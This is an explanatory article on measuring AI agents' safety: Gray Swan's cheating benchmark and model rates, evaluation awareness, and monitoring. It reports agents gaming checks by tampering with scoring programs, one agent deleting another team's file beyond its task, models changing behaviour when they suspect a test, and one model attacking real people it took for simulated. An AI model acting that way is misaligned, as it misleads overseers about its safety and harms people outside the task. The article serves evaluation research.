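Refusals matter less when the danger lies in how an agent carries out a legitimate task. In December 2026 Gray Swan, which sells security tests to AI developers, launched its public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or crossing boundaries they should respect. In one scenario, Faisal reports, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

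Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and repeated each variant of a scenario five times. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table gives the rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
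| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The results are good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats much more than GPT-6.2 Astra when a task offers similar opportunities. They are much weaker evidence of differences between models next to each other in the table. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the upper end nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. A model with a low average can also cheat often in a single scenario. GPT-6.2 Astra would get 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24.

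The rates also don't predict how often agents cheat at work, which depends on how often real tasks offer a shortcut. The choice of tasks can also change how models compare. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark, although the two tie in Gray Swan's table.

Instructions and counting rules also affect measured rates of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that had counted as passes. An earlier, similar audit found 3.4%, and the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of a set of logs. NIST's figure isn't limited to passes, so it would probably be lower even if the models behaved identically. When Kouremetis gave the models the strictest of three sets of instructions,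 their tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests. Because the model may miss some cases, AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The figures in Gray Swan's table therefore shouldn't be compared directly with anyone else's.

It doesn't rank overall safety either. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in material an agent reads, although they cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to companies in the table. Gray Swan keeps the test items secret to protect them from contamination, so outsiders can't easily check them for bias.

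### When a model recognises the test

Safety tests are useful only if models behave much the same when nobody is testing them. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often remark that they are in an evaluation, guess at its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an adversarial search would find fewer failures and a broad test suite would overstate the model's average safety.

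Peralice found a clear case of this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated less with or without the line, but adding it doubled the gap between the models from 23 to 46 percentage points. This shows how recognising a test can distort a comparison, though Peralice calls the work tentative and it covers only one task.

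When a model recognizes a test, its results can also look worse than they should. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results a lot. They improved if the stated purpose was right and got worse if it was wrong.

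Mistaking real people for simulated ones could explain part of the AISI incident. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without a valid justification, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks its surroundings are simulated. This is sensible, since a model that wrongly thinks so can harm real people. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested.

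Because the effect can go either way, testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount and need to measure it for each model. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic tried to do part of this by examining models' internal activity. Anthropic linked a sense of being tested to something the model chose to do in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. Cheema complains that Anthropic didn't report whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, which readers of the audit most need to know.

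### Would more realistic tests help?

Tests with real people should be harder for a model to recognise, because the conversations look like ordinary use. But ordinary conversations rarely test a model's safety, as the many ties on trust and safety in *HUMAINE* suggested. If testers ask participants to raise dangerous subjects, the conversations start to look like tests again. Red-teaming contests also have human participants, but a model could recognise many of their messages as attacks.

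Realistic surroundings alone don't ensure that a model treats a situation as real. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often treated the real internet and real people as part of the exercise. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison suggests a more promising approach: build tests from situations that occur in real use, and check whether models behave the same way in the tests as in use. The study didn't vary human participation separately, so it doesn't show how much that would add.

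OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with adversarial audits, simulated deployment and monitoring of models in use. Monitoring avoids much of the problem because the situations are real, and it can measure how often failures occur, which red teaming can't. But it only counts the failures that monitors catch, and some of the harm may already have happened by then. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests of models before release, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are getting weaker.
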